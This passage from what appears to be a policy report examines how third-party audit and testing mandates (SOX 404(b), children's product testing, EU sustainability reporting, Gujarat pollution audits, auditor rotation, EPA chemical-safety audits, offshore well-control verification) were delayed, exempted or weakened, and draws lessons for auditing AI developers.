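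The researchers estimate that each exempt company saves an average of $73,165 a year in fees. The $388 million in saved fees therefore represents about 5,300 yearly audits that nobody performed, and the $719 million in losses averages about $136,000 per missed audit. Every exempt company saves the fee, but the losses fall on the companies with serious weaknesses that an auditor would have exposed. The audit is like insurance in that most companies that pay for it in a given year will find they didn't need it.

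The result depends on what counts as a saving. Ge and colleagues counted audit fees, but an audit also takes up employees' time and sometimes requires consultants. If each dollar of fees saved came with another 85 cents of these other savings, the exemption would have broken even. That is possible, since the GAO calculates from a 2013 survey that auditors' fees made up almost half of companies' total spending on section 404. But much of the other half pays for the managers' own assessment, which exempt companies still have to carry out. The calculation also leaves out any loss of confidence among investors in small companies generally, which would add to the exemption's cost. The study therefore gives moderate reason to think the exemption cost more than it saved, but there is real doubt about how much more.

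### What the later exemptions did

Dodd-Frank required a review of the exemption it created. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies generally restated their accounts at a higher rate than covered ones, and suggested that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained the auditor's opinion. Disclosure was an inexpensive way to preserve some of the mandate's transparency. In 2020, the SEC added a check box for this disclosure to the annual report form.

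More recent figures are mixed. From 2021 to 2024, managers reported ineffective controls at about 42 percent of companies in the SEC's smallest category, 16 percent in the middle one and 5 percent in the largest. About a quarter of the smallest had reported ineffective controls for four years in a row. But small companies also have weaker controls for other reasons, such as having few accountants, so the comparison can't show what the audit contributes. Excluding emerging growth companies, serious restatement rates were much closer, at 5.4 percent a year in the smallest category and 4.8 percent in the middle one. This is mildly reassuring, although an error leads to a restatement only if somebody finds it.

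The best evidence for a later exemption is a 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited on the 2020 change. They compared low-revenue companies that had just become exempt with companies that still had to comply, and found no significant difference in disclosures of weak controls or in the quality of financial reporting. But the newly exempt companies had recently been through audits, and the SEC itself expects any deterioration in controls to be gradual.

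Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies chose to buy the audit in 2024. The SEC infers that most of them think it isn't worth the money, but concedes that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company. The auditor also tests managers' own work, and the share-price study by Hochberg and colleagues suggested that some managers opposed strict rules partly for reasons other than cost.

The 2010 and 2020 exemptions mostly covered companies for which the audit was a heavy expense, as Romano's account of repair predicts, although the net benefit of the 2010 exemption is doubtful. The 2026 proposal fits Coffee's account of retreat better. Most of the research on costs concerns companies far smaller than those the proposal would exempt, and Zhang's results suggest that investors in larger companies did not mind the audit much. The SEC recognizes that the burden is relatively smaller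 for these companies, but argues that they also need the audit less because analysts, journalists and big investors watch them closely.

### Outside testing of children's products

In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which passed the House by 424 to 1. The act set strict limits on lead and other hazards in products for children aged 12 and under. It also required manufacturers and importers to have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had accepted. Testing a product differs from auditing a company, but both raise the question of who has to pay an outsider to check.

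The requirement applied equally to large toy companies and people sewing dolls at home. Laboratories charge by the test, so a company that makes a million copies of a toy spends a fraction of a cent on each, while someone who makes 50 might spend more on tests than the toys would earn. Craft toymakers, who had played no part in the recalls, organized a campaign against the rule. Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law, got permission in 2009 to use its own laboratories under a clause that allowed this if the company shielded them from internal pressure.

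In January 2009, days before much of the testing was to begin, the CPSC suspended enforcement of many of the testing and certification rules for a year. It later extended the suspension for lead content until the end of 2011. The limits on lead stayed in force, so selling a toy with too much lead was still illegal, even though nobody had to have a laboratory test its lead content. The CPSC also still required outside testing where it considered the hazards most urgent, including for lead paint, cribs, pacifiers, small parts that a child could choke on, and lead in metal jewelry.

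Congress then passed a permanent fix in August 2011, with only two votes against it in the House. Small makers can register for relief if their yearly revenue from consumer products is no more than $1 million, a limit that rises with inflation. For any product of which they made no more than 7,500 units, they can then rely on their own tests or other evidence instead of using an outside laboratory. They still have to meet the safety limits and certify that they do, and they still need outside tests for lead paint, cribs, pacifiers, small parts and metal jewelry.

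The 2011 relief for small makers did little for large manufacturers, which had to test once the suspensions ended. Congress wrote limits on the relief into the statute, based on the size of the maker and the danger of the product. Section 404(b) has no comparable limit based on risk, so a small company with complicated accounts and a history of errors gets the same exemption as one with a single product and well-kept books.

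### Sustainability reports in the EU

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, required companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions and to have an outsider check the report. The European Commission expected it to reach about 50,000 companies. Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees reported first, in 2025. Other large companies were to follow in 2026, and small and medium-sized listed companies in 2027.

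The checks were to start at limited assurance, the lighter of the two levels. The directive required the Commission to study whether auditors and companies could manage the stronger level, reasonable assurance, and to adopt standards for it by October 2028 if they could.

In February 2025, the Commission proposed an "omnibus" package that would free about 80 percent of these companies from the directive. Lawmakers first adopted a "stop-the-clock" directive in April 2025, which postponed reporting by two years for every company that hadn't yet started. The final law, in February 2026, then kept the duty only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue. The Commission had proposed the same employee threshold but a much lower financial one. Most of the companies that got the two-year delay will never have to file a report.

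A company must exceed both thresholds to be covered. A company with 5,000 employees and €400 million in revenue is therefore exempt, and so is a commodity trader with 900 employees and €10 billion in revenue.

The omnibus also removed the planned move to reasonable assurance. The Commission said this would keep the cost of assurance from rising, but it can't help small businesses, because it affects only companies that still have to report. Better arguments for the change are that sustainability reports contain many estimates, such as emissions by a supplier's supplier, for which an auditor may struggle to find solid evidence, and that the EU was rewriting the reporting standards at the same time. Those are reasons to postpone the 2028 date, but deleting the plan also removed the EU's duty to find out whether stronger checks had become feasible.

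### Delay first, and small companies in front

All three mandates were delayed before any companies were exempted. A delay is easy to grant because officials only have to decide that companies aren't ready, not whether the audit is worthwhile. It also makes a later exemption easier to justify. Companies have little reason to build the systems they would need while they wait, so they are still unready when the date arrives. Because they haven't been audited, supporters of the mandate can't point to problems that audits caught at these companies. Legislators can then present an exemption as leaving things as they are, which was true for small American companies in 2010 and for most of the European companies in 2026.

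An exemption requires a threshold, and once it exists, opponents of the audit only have to argue about where it should be set. The SEC's threshold has gone from $75 million to a proposed $2 billion in this way. The EU put the exemption and the higher threshold in a single law.

At each stage, the public argument for weakening the mandate was the burden on small companies. When an SEC advisory committee asked whether small companies should be exempt from section 404, one reply in the SEC's *Responses to ACSPC Request for Public Input* (2005) began, "Small businesses need all the help they can get". The evidence from the $75 million line shows that the complaint had substance. But the SEC was still citing the burden on "smaller registrants" in 2026, when most of the companies it proposed to exempt had floats above $700 million. In the EU, most small businesses were never directly subject to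 the directive. They objected that large customers would pass the work on to them by asking for data. The omnibus did limit such requests, but it could have done so without exempting a company with 900 employees.

The children's product law is the exception, since its relief has stayed confined to very small makers. This is probably because the law sets fixed limits and any parent can understand why someone should test a crib. Resolving the craft toymakers' complaint may also have protected the rest of the mandate, because large manufacturers could no longer use it. But the 2010 exemption from section 404(b) resolved the smallest companies' complaint too, and pressure for wider exemptions continued. Opponents of AI laws that start at $500 million in revenue can invoke small developers only by arguing that these will one day grow large enough to be audited, or that a company with that much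 revenue is still small.

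## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies that must be audited can usually choose the auditor, pay its fee and hire a different firm the next year, as AI developers in Illinois can. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, even where the law requires a thorough audit and bans fees that depend on the result.

### How the client's choice affects the report

Suppose an audit firm has three clients, each paying $1 million a year, and finds that one of them broke its own safety framework. If the firm reports the breach, it still collects this year's fee. But the client can hire another auditor next year, which would cost the firm a third of its income, and the other two clients may worry about their own audits. If the firm calls the breach a matter of interpretation, it probably keeps all three clients, and outsiders may never learn about the breach. A ban on result-based fees covers only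 the current year's fee, so it doesn't remove the pressure to keep clients happy.

Competition among auditors makes the problem worse. A firm can attract clients by being known as lenient, and it can undercut its rivals by doing less work, since a client that only wants a clean report gains nothing from careful testing. A firm that does this risks losing its reputation with the people who rely on its reports, and a regulator may bar it from auditing, but only if somebody finds out that a report was wrong.

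### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of a remedy comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996, its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have yearly environmental audits. The plants hired and paid the auditors, but the state's pollution board had to recertify each audit team every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

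*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that nobody trusted. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The pollution board barely looked at the reports. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't acting on them, but the court refused.

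The researchers and the board tested a new system on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
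- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

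Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of readings for particles from boiler chimneys that fell just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it. An auditor who was inventing a pass would be likely to put readings in that range.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
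|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **New system** | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. The 39 percent in the table suggests that some auditors were still understating pollution.

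In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them than at their other plants. More honest auditors signing up for the new system therefore doesn't explain the result. All of these firms held state certificates, so registering AI auditors, as some bills propose, would not remove the conflict of interest by itself.

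The plants responded by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the researchers' own network, gives as 28 percent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate audits exposed only the dirtiest plants to severe penalties. The board seldom took its toughest measures against plants slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases.

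The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' behavior. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers thought the readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations. About 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a typical year, which a better way of choosing auditors can't fix.

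### Why nobody can credit one part of the package

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately, so the evidence on which parts mattered is only suggestive. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time. In the old system, auditors also seem to have become more accurate after somebody rechecked one of their client plants.

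Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no more work, or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the rechecks. Random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. A legislature that adopted only the central pool couldn't expect the 80 percent improvement.

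The package appears to have been worth its cost. The researchers tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that the results could fade over a longer period if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

### Why Gujarat could adopt the remedy

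The pollution board approved a revised scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that supported the study. The scheme included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. 3ie's description doesn't mention the accuracy bonus. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials can influence who audits a plant. The plants pay the fixed fee themselves. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate these statewide audits have been.

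The blogger gulzar05 (2015) complained that the experiment had proved the obvious, because some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings, and officials at the board must have discussed the idea many times. In the blogger's view, the study mattered because it gave the board the momentum to overcome internal resistance.

The politics were also unusually easy. The board could change the scheme without a vote in the legislature. The plants in the experiment were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each. Many auditors stood to gain, and more applied to join the new system than it had room for, probably because it paid better. In the cases that follow, the largest companies and the firms that check them both preferred the existing arrangement.

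### The Franken amendment

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the bank selling the bond usually chooses and pays the agency. A rating is an opinion about a product rather than an audit of a company, but the conflict of interest is the same. Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings from an agency paid by bond sellers with ratings from one paid by investors. The gap was larger where the agency paid by sellers had more business at stake.

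In May 2010, while the Senate was debating the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed an amendment to stop banks from choosing which agency first rated their products. A board overseen by the SEC would assign the agency instead, according to Wicker's *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate*. The Senate adopted the amendment by 64 votes to 35. Eleven Republicans voted for it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*.

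Christopher Dodd, who managed the bill, voted no. In CNNMoney's *Senate moves to curb ratings agency conflicts* (2010), he called the proposal "a sort-of wheel of fortune" and said he didn't know how it would turn out. International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters* reports that he saw merit in it but wanted more study. The next month, while the two chambers negotiated the final text, Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, proposed turning the amendment into a study. Fortune's *Moody's, S&P get a study break* (2010) cites a critic who suggested that the study was meant to spare legislators' feelings.

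The final clause, section 939F, required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it found that an alternative would serve the public better, according to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman and Cutler. This made an assignment system the default, as Franken wanted, but left the decision to the SEC. GlobalCapital's *Industry Gears Up Opposition To Franken Amendment* reported that industry officials were organizing against the clause. The SEC sent its report to Congress in December 2012. Seven months later, Franken again raised the conflict of interest on the Senate floor and said his provision had given the SEC "the authority" to write rules, according to the Congressional Record's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2013).

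Dodd's worry was reasonable, because no one had run such a system for ratings, and a board might have sent a complicated product to an agency with little experience of it. The Senate could have addressed this by first trying the system on a few types of bond, as Gujarat did with two regions. CEPR's *NYT and WaPo Can't Find Out About Franken Amendment*, a critical commentary from a left-leaning think tank, blames Frank for the delay and argues that the system would otherwise have taken effect with the rest of the act. The amendment won a recorded public vote and then lost its force in the negotiations that followed, which fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics well.

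### Auditor rotation in Europe

Mandatory rotation is a milder remedy. The company still chooses and pays its auditor but must change firms after a fixed number of years. The auditor then has less future income to protect, and it knows that a successor will review its work.

In October 2010, after the financial crisis, the European Commission began by asking whether a third party, "perhaps a regulator", should appoint and pay the auditors of large companies and banks. It knew of only one such model, among German cooperatives and savings banks. The Commission also asked about auditor rotation, and cited a 2006 study in which 31 percent of companies had not changed their auditor for more than 15 years.

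The European Commission's *Summary of Responses* (2011) covers 688 replies to its consultation on audit policy. The audit profession sent 59 percent of them, including more than 200 identical letters from Germany. Investors, employees and analysts, who use audited accounts, sent 22 in total. The four largest audit networks, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, saw no conflict in letting companies appoint their auditors, and they also opposed making companies change auditors periodically.

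Self-interest doesn't explain all the opposition. Most of the investors who replied also rejected appointment by a regulator, because they thought it would make auditors less accountable to shareholders. Many public authorities opposed mandatory rotation. But the CFA Institute (2010), which represents investment professionals, saw a case for letting regulators appoint and pay the auditors of banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Some small audit firms were open to the idea for listed companies, as long as enough small firms got access to the work.

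In November 2011, Michel Barnier, the EU's commissioner for financial markets, published a proposal that let companies keep choosing their own auditors. They would have had to change firms after six years, or nine if they used two firms, and wait four years before going back, according to a European Commission memo. City A.M.'s *Barnier moves forward with his assault on Big Four accountants* reports that Barnier had already given up on making joint audits compulsory for all major companies, after opposition from the Big Four accounting networks and from member states such as Belgium.

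KPMG and Deloitte objected to the proposals that remained. In Deutsche Welle's *Audit time* (2011), KPMG's European head, Rolf Nonnenmacher, said auditor rotation would seriously disrupt large companies and "have no positive effect on audit quality". David Sproul of Deloitte warned of unnecessary disruption and cost.

| | 2011 proposal | 2014 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic limit** | 6 years | 10 years |
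| **Longest possible term with one firm** | 6 years | 20 years, if the company puts the audit out to public tender |
| **Longest possible term with joint auditors** | 9 years | 24 years |

The 2014 law, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, contains the longer terms. Each member state decides whether to allow them and can also set a limit below ten years (Accountancy Europe, 2022). *Europe's new experiment* (2017), a review by the accounting firm Mazars, found that most states had chosen the 20-year option, while Bulgaria had set a limit of seven years and Italy and Portugal nine. In most of the EU, companies can therefore keep an auditor more than three times as long as the Commission first proposed. But the rule became law, and a company that has used the same firm for 30 years now has to change.

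### The American vote against rotation

The United States never adopted a rotation rule. In August 2011, the audit regulator, the PCAOB, asked for comments on one. It wrote of a "fundamental conflict" in the existing system, according to the accountants' society report *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation* (NYSSCPA). The PCAOB received more than 600 comments, and 96 percent opposed mandatory rotation, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' report *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013). The opponents listed in the committee's report include the asset manager BlackRock, the Walt Disney Company, Procter & Gamble, the Business Roundtable, the National Association of Corporate Directors and the US Chamber of Commerce.

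The committee voted 52–0 for a bill to ban the PCAOB from requiring rotation, and the House passed it in July 2013 by 321 votes to 62. In *American Institute of CPAs Applauds House Passage*, the head of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, called the vote "a clear message" to regulators in the United States and Europe. The bill's sponsor, Robert Hurt, had told the House that Europe was considering rotation partly because it believed the United States would go ahead with the PCAOB's idea. A House vote alone can't change the law, but in February 2014 the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, said the board was no longer pursuing rotation. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* lists accounting firms, companies and their audit committees as the idea's main opponents.

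This episode only partly fits the theory of quiet politics, because the House acted in a recorded vote with support from both parties. But few voters were probably following the subject, and almost no organized group was asking for rotation. Accounting firms joined their clients in opposing rotation, which would have limited how long they could keep those clients, just as some firms had resisted limits on consulting work after Sarbanes-Oxley.

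In this dispute too, Congress ordered a study, this one from the GAO, instead of requiring rotation when it wrote Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, even though three former SEC chairmen had testified for rotation. The GAO concluded in 2003 that rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent, and that the act's other reforms needed several years before anyone could judge them. The 2013 bill would have required an updated study but banned rotation without waiting for it. Representative Maxine Waters, who had added the study, said in the Congressional Record's *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013) that it would help a future Congress judge whether the ban was wise.

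### Breast implants and the certifier's role

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk medical device applies to a notified body of its choice and pays for the assessment. No public authority approves medical devices before they go on sale. There were about 80 notified bodies in 2012, and national governments designated and monitored them, according to the European Commission (2012).

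The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and the design file for its breast implants. AFP's *EU takes steps to improve breast implant safety* (2017) reports that PIP then filled implants with industrial silicone, which cost a seventh as much as the medical grade. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

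Courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier should have caught the fraud. A French commercial court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay compensation in November 2013, according to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. German courts dismissed a patient's claim, and a French court sided with the certifier in 2015. In January 2017, another French court ordered it to pay €60 million to 20,000 women. The German case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CMS, 2017), which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

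The Paris Court of Appeal later held TÜV Rheinland partly liable. In the company's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, its lawyer replied that TÜV Rheinland had acted diligently and that under the regulations "it was not its role to track down the fraud".

The PIP case is weaker evidence about who should pay the auditor than is sometimes assumed. TÜV Rheinland says it never saw signs of the fraud, and a government-chosen inspector who announced visits and relied on the same documents might have missed it too. But lax inspection is related to who pays the auditor. A certifier that made surprise visits and cut open implants without being legally required to would have been more expensive and less welcome, and manufacturers could have gone to a competitor.

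The EU responded by supervising the certifiers more closely. Since 2013, officials from the European Commission and different countries have had to assess notified bodies together, which the Commission says has made their standards more consistent. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires surprise visits at least once every five years, with tests on samples, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. But the regulation kept private notified bodies, so high-risk devices still don't need the central public approval that many new drugs do, and manufacturers still choose who certifies them.

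### Expertise, cost and confidentiality

The most serious objection to assigning or rotating auditors is that a new auditor needs time to understand a client. A witness for corporate secretaries told the House that audits tend to be worse in the first years of an engagement. Academics who replied to the European Commission said that new auditors are less likely to detect fraud, but that long-serving ones are more exposed to pressure from managers. They suggested a period of overlap in which the old firm passes on what it knows.

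This objection is weaker in Gujarat, where auditors used standard procedures to measure the same pollutants everywhere. A frontier AI developer is closer to a multinational company, whose auditor may need months to learn how it works. That is a reason not to assign a new auditor every year, but someone other than the developer could still choose the auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

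Opponents' figures suggest that the cost of rotation is modest. In the GAO's 2003 survey, nearly all the larger audit firms expected a first-year audit to cost over 20 percent more than later ones. An extra 20 percent once every ten years adds 2 percent to the average yearly cost. Representative Gregory Meeks, the bill's cosponsor, cited another 17 percent for selecting the new firm, which would raise the total to just under 4 percent. Companies in a Business Roundtable survey put the full cost of a change, including managers' time, at between $500,000 and more than $5 million. In Gujarat, the fee nearly doubled, but the cheaper audits had often been worthless.

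Confidentiality is harder to assess because the experiment involved pollution readings, which are much less sensitive than a model's weights. Each rotation gives another firm access to a company's secrets, and in a small field the new AI auditor may recently have worked for a rival. Rules such as letting auditors read documents only on the developer's premises would work equally well whoever hired the auditors. Companies can also use confidentiality to hide the conflict. Investors complained to the European Commission that companies and departing auditors often cited confidentiality when refusing to explain why they had parted.

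A shortage of qualified firms would limit any of these remedies. Disney said only four firms could audit a company like it, and Procter & Gamble was using all four, one as its auditor and three as consultants. AI developers may have even fewer firms to choose from, and random assignment would change little if only two were qualified. But the argument about shareholders' rights is much weaker for AI, because a safety audit mainly protects people who own no shares in the developer. One of the four big audit networks warned that a regulator that appointed auditors would be blamed for every failure, which may make agencies reluctant to appoint them.

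Legislators who can't stop developers from choosing their own auditors could still pay another body to repeat a random sample of the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues expected rechecks alone to have only a weak effect, because clients would still reward leniency. But rechecks may be the easiest part of the package to enact, since they let developers keep an auditor who knows them.

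## How agencies and governments undo audits after a law passes

Once an audit requirement is law, an agency usually has to write the detailed rules, approve or supervise the auditors, and pursue companies that don't comply. It can weaken the requirement by repealing or narrowing its own rules, by not enforcing them, or by never setting up something they depend on. Legislators can also target the body that supervises the auditors. Companies would still need audits, but people might not notice if the audits got worse.

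These changes attract less attention than a vote on a bill, mainly because few require elected politicians to take a recorded position. An agency can stop enforcing a rule without publishing anything. To repeal a rule, it has to publish its plan and invite comments, but the notice may run to dozens of dense pages in an official journal.

### Audits after chemical accidents

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a safety program for about 12,500 refineries, chemical plants, water treatment works, refrigerated warehouses and other sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Since 1996, all but the lowest-risk operations have had to audit their compliance every three years, but a site's own staff can do the audit.

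In April 2013, a fire and explosion at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. A week before he left office, EPA issued the resulting rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017). It required a site that had a reportable accident to hire an outside auditor or assemble a team led by one. EPA had already softened this requirement after industry criticism. According to Husch Blackwell's *EPA Administrator Signs Final Amendments to the Risk Management Program* (2016), the final version let in-house staff join the team, no longer required a professional engineer, and no longer made sites send every report to regulators.

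The EPA estimated that the audits would cost $9.8 million a year, out of about $131 million for the whole rule. Accidents at these sites were causing about $275 million of measurable damage a year, but the agency couldn't say how much of it the rule would prevent. Preventing about 3.6 percent of that damage would have covered the cost of the audits.

Two industry groups and 11 states led by Louisiana petitioned the new administration against the rule. The administration postponed the rule until February 2019 while it reconsidered, but a federal appeals court struck down the postponement in August 2018. The court held that the agency couldn't suspend a safety rule for so long just because it might later change the rule. The agency then had to repeal the audits through the slower process of proposing a new rule, answering comments and giving reasons. About 76,000 of the 77,360 comments it received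 were letters and signatures from a dozen form-letter campaigns. An agency has to answer the arguments in such comments, but it doesn't have to follow the majority.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) completed the repeal that December. The agency argued that enforcing the older rules against the worst performers could prevent accidents at lower cost than imposing new duties on everyone. It also wanted to keep its rules consistent with those of the federal workplace safety agency. EPA's *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2019) calls outside audits "not necessary" because the agency could still require them in suitable cases. It adds that at least 90 percent of sites had reported no accidents from 2007 to 2016, and that fewer than 2 percent of sites accounted for nearly half of the accidents.

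The audit duty generally applied only after an accident, so the 90 percent of sites without one would hardly ever have had to pay for an outside audit. Those figures are a much better argument against another part of the 2017 rule, which required refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technologies whether or not they had had an accident. That requirement accounted for $70 million of the roughly $88 million that the repeal saved each year, and the audits accounted for $9.8 million. SOCMA, a trade group for specialty chemical makers, praised the "complete rescission" of both.

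In 2024, the Biden administration brought the audits back. It first proposed them mainly for sites with two accidents in five years, but the final rule required one after a single accident. The agency reasoned that people living nearby shouldn't have to suffer a second accident before an outsider examined the site. The rule also barred auditors from taking a job with the site's owner for two years, and it required the owner to give the board's audit committee the company's response to the audit. Six trade groups, including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, challenged the rule in court (*Petition for Review, National Association of Chemical Distributors v. EPA*, 2024). According to Bracewell's *Compliance with a Few of EPA's New RMP Program Changes Required* (2024), the most significant new duties had a three-year deadline, so they would not apply until 2027.

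In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed two alternatives. The first would repeal the audits again. The second would keep them for sites with two accidents in five years, but they would expire after ten years unless the agency renewed them. It would also drop the two-year employment ban and the duty to report to the board. That August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal.

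| Year | Which sites need an outside audit | EPA's estimate for the audits, per year | Share of the rule's total cost or savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Those with one accident | $9.8 million cost | 7% |
| 2019 | None | $9.8 million saved | 11% |
| 2024 | Those with one accident | About $7.5 million cost, as estimated in 2026 | – |
| 2026, first option | None | $7.5 million saved | 3% |
| 2026, second option | Those with two accidents in five years, for ten years | $1.9 million saved | 1% |

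### An argument from missing data

The agency's main reason in 2026 is that it has too little data to show that outside audits work. It also worries that there are too few qualified auditors and that a bad audit could distract a site from real dangers. It blames its own record too, conceding that "the Agency's inconsistency has caused regulatory uncertainty" for companies.

EPA does lack data, partly because of the earlier repeal. In *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), a web page about the plan, the agency acknowledges that most of the key provisions of the 2017 rule never took effect. If it repeals the 2024 rule before 2027, it will have created and abolished the same audit requirement twice without learning what the audits would have found. Its best evidence comes from audits it required when settling cases against individual companies. EPA says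 these audits brought "clear direct benefit", but that there were too few to generalize from.

The agency also points out that 65 percent of the 801 sites that had an accident from 2004 to 2013 didn't have another within ten years, so many audits would go to sites that might not need them. But the other 35 percent did have another, while at most 10 percent of all sites had any accident from 2007 to 2016, so one accident seems to be a fairly good sign that a site will have more.

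The second option has some merit, because it would at least produce audits to study. It also resembles Romano's idea that laws should expire unless a review supports them. However, the agency suggests judging the audits partly by comparing each site's accidents before and after its audit. Sites with two accidents in five years will usually have fewer in the next five even if nobody audits them, because part of their record was bad luck. The audits would look more effective than they were. It would be fairer to choose at random which sites to audit after a first accident, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned plants to the new system.

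The two sides also describe accident trends differently. In 2019, the EPA said significant accidents had fallen by more than half since the program's original requirements took effect in 1999. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people have risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. Both could be true, since they refer to different periods.

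### Offshore drilling and the verifiers nobody approved

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The well's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutters meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed. In 2016, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, adopted a well control rule to make such failures less likely.

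The 2016 rule created "BSEE-approved verification organizations", private bodies that would check blowout preventers. Drilling companies would have had to use a government-approved one, which is stricter than letting them hire any qualified firm. The rule took effect that July, but BSEE deferred some provisions (BSEE, 2016).

The bureau never drew up the list of approved organizations, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, and it dropped the idea when it revised the rule in 2019. Companies could now use an independent third party for these checks, and they no longer needed the approved organizations' report on the equipment's mechanical integrity (BSEE, 2019). The inspectors still need professional standing, which they can get by belonging to a licensed engineering firm or a technical classification society, a body that certifies ships and rigs.

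The revision therefore kept outside checks but removed the government's say over who did them. It also kept most of the rest of the 2016 rule. WorkBoat's *BSEE issues revised Well Control Rule* reports that 274 of 342 provisions stayed the same, and that the bureau said none of its changes contradicted the 424 recommendations that followed Deepwater Horizon. Critics said the changes ended too many technical reviews. API, the oil industry's main trade association, said in *Well Control Rule Enhances Safe Offshore Operations* (2019) that the revision "strengthens the rule". That is hard to accept for the change to outside checks, although other parts of the revision did add requirements for blowout preventers.

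Drilling companies and their inspectors probably noticed little difference in 2019, because no approved organizations existed. The bureau's earlier failure to approve any mattered more than the revision. The bureau received over 118,000 comments on the revision, according to the Department of the Interior's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019), but it had not needed to ask for comments before leaving the list of approved organizations empty.

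The next administration partly reversed course. BSEE (2022) proposed requiring the independent third parties to be accredited, which would have restored some outside control over their quality. The final rule included a requirement on their qualifications, according to Offshore's *Interior Department finalizes new Well Control Rule*, but the government did not resume approving a list of verifiers.

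### New York City's audits of hiring software

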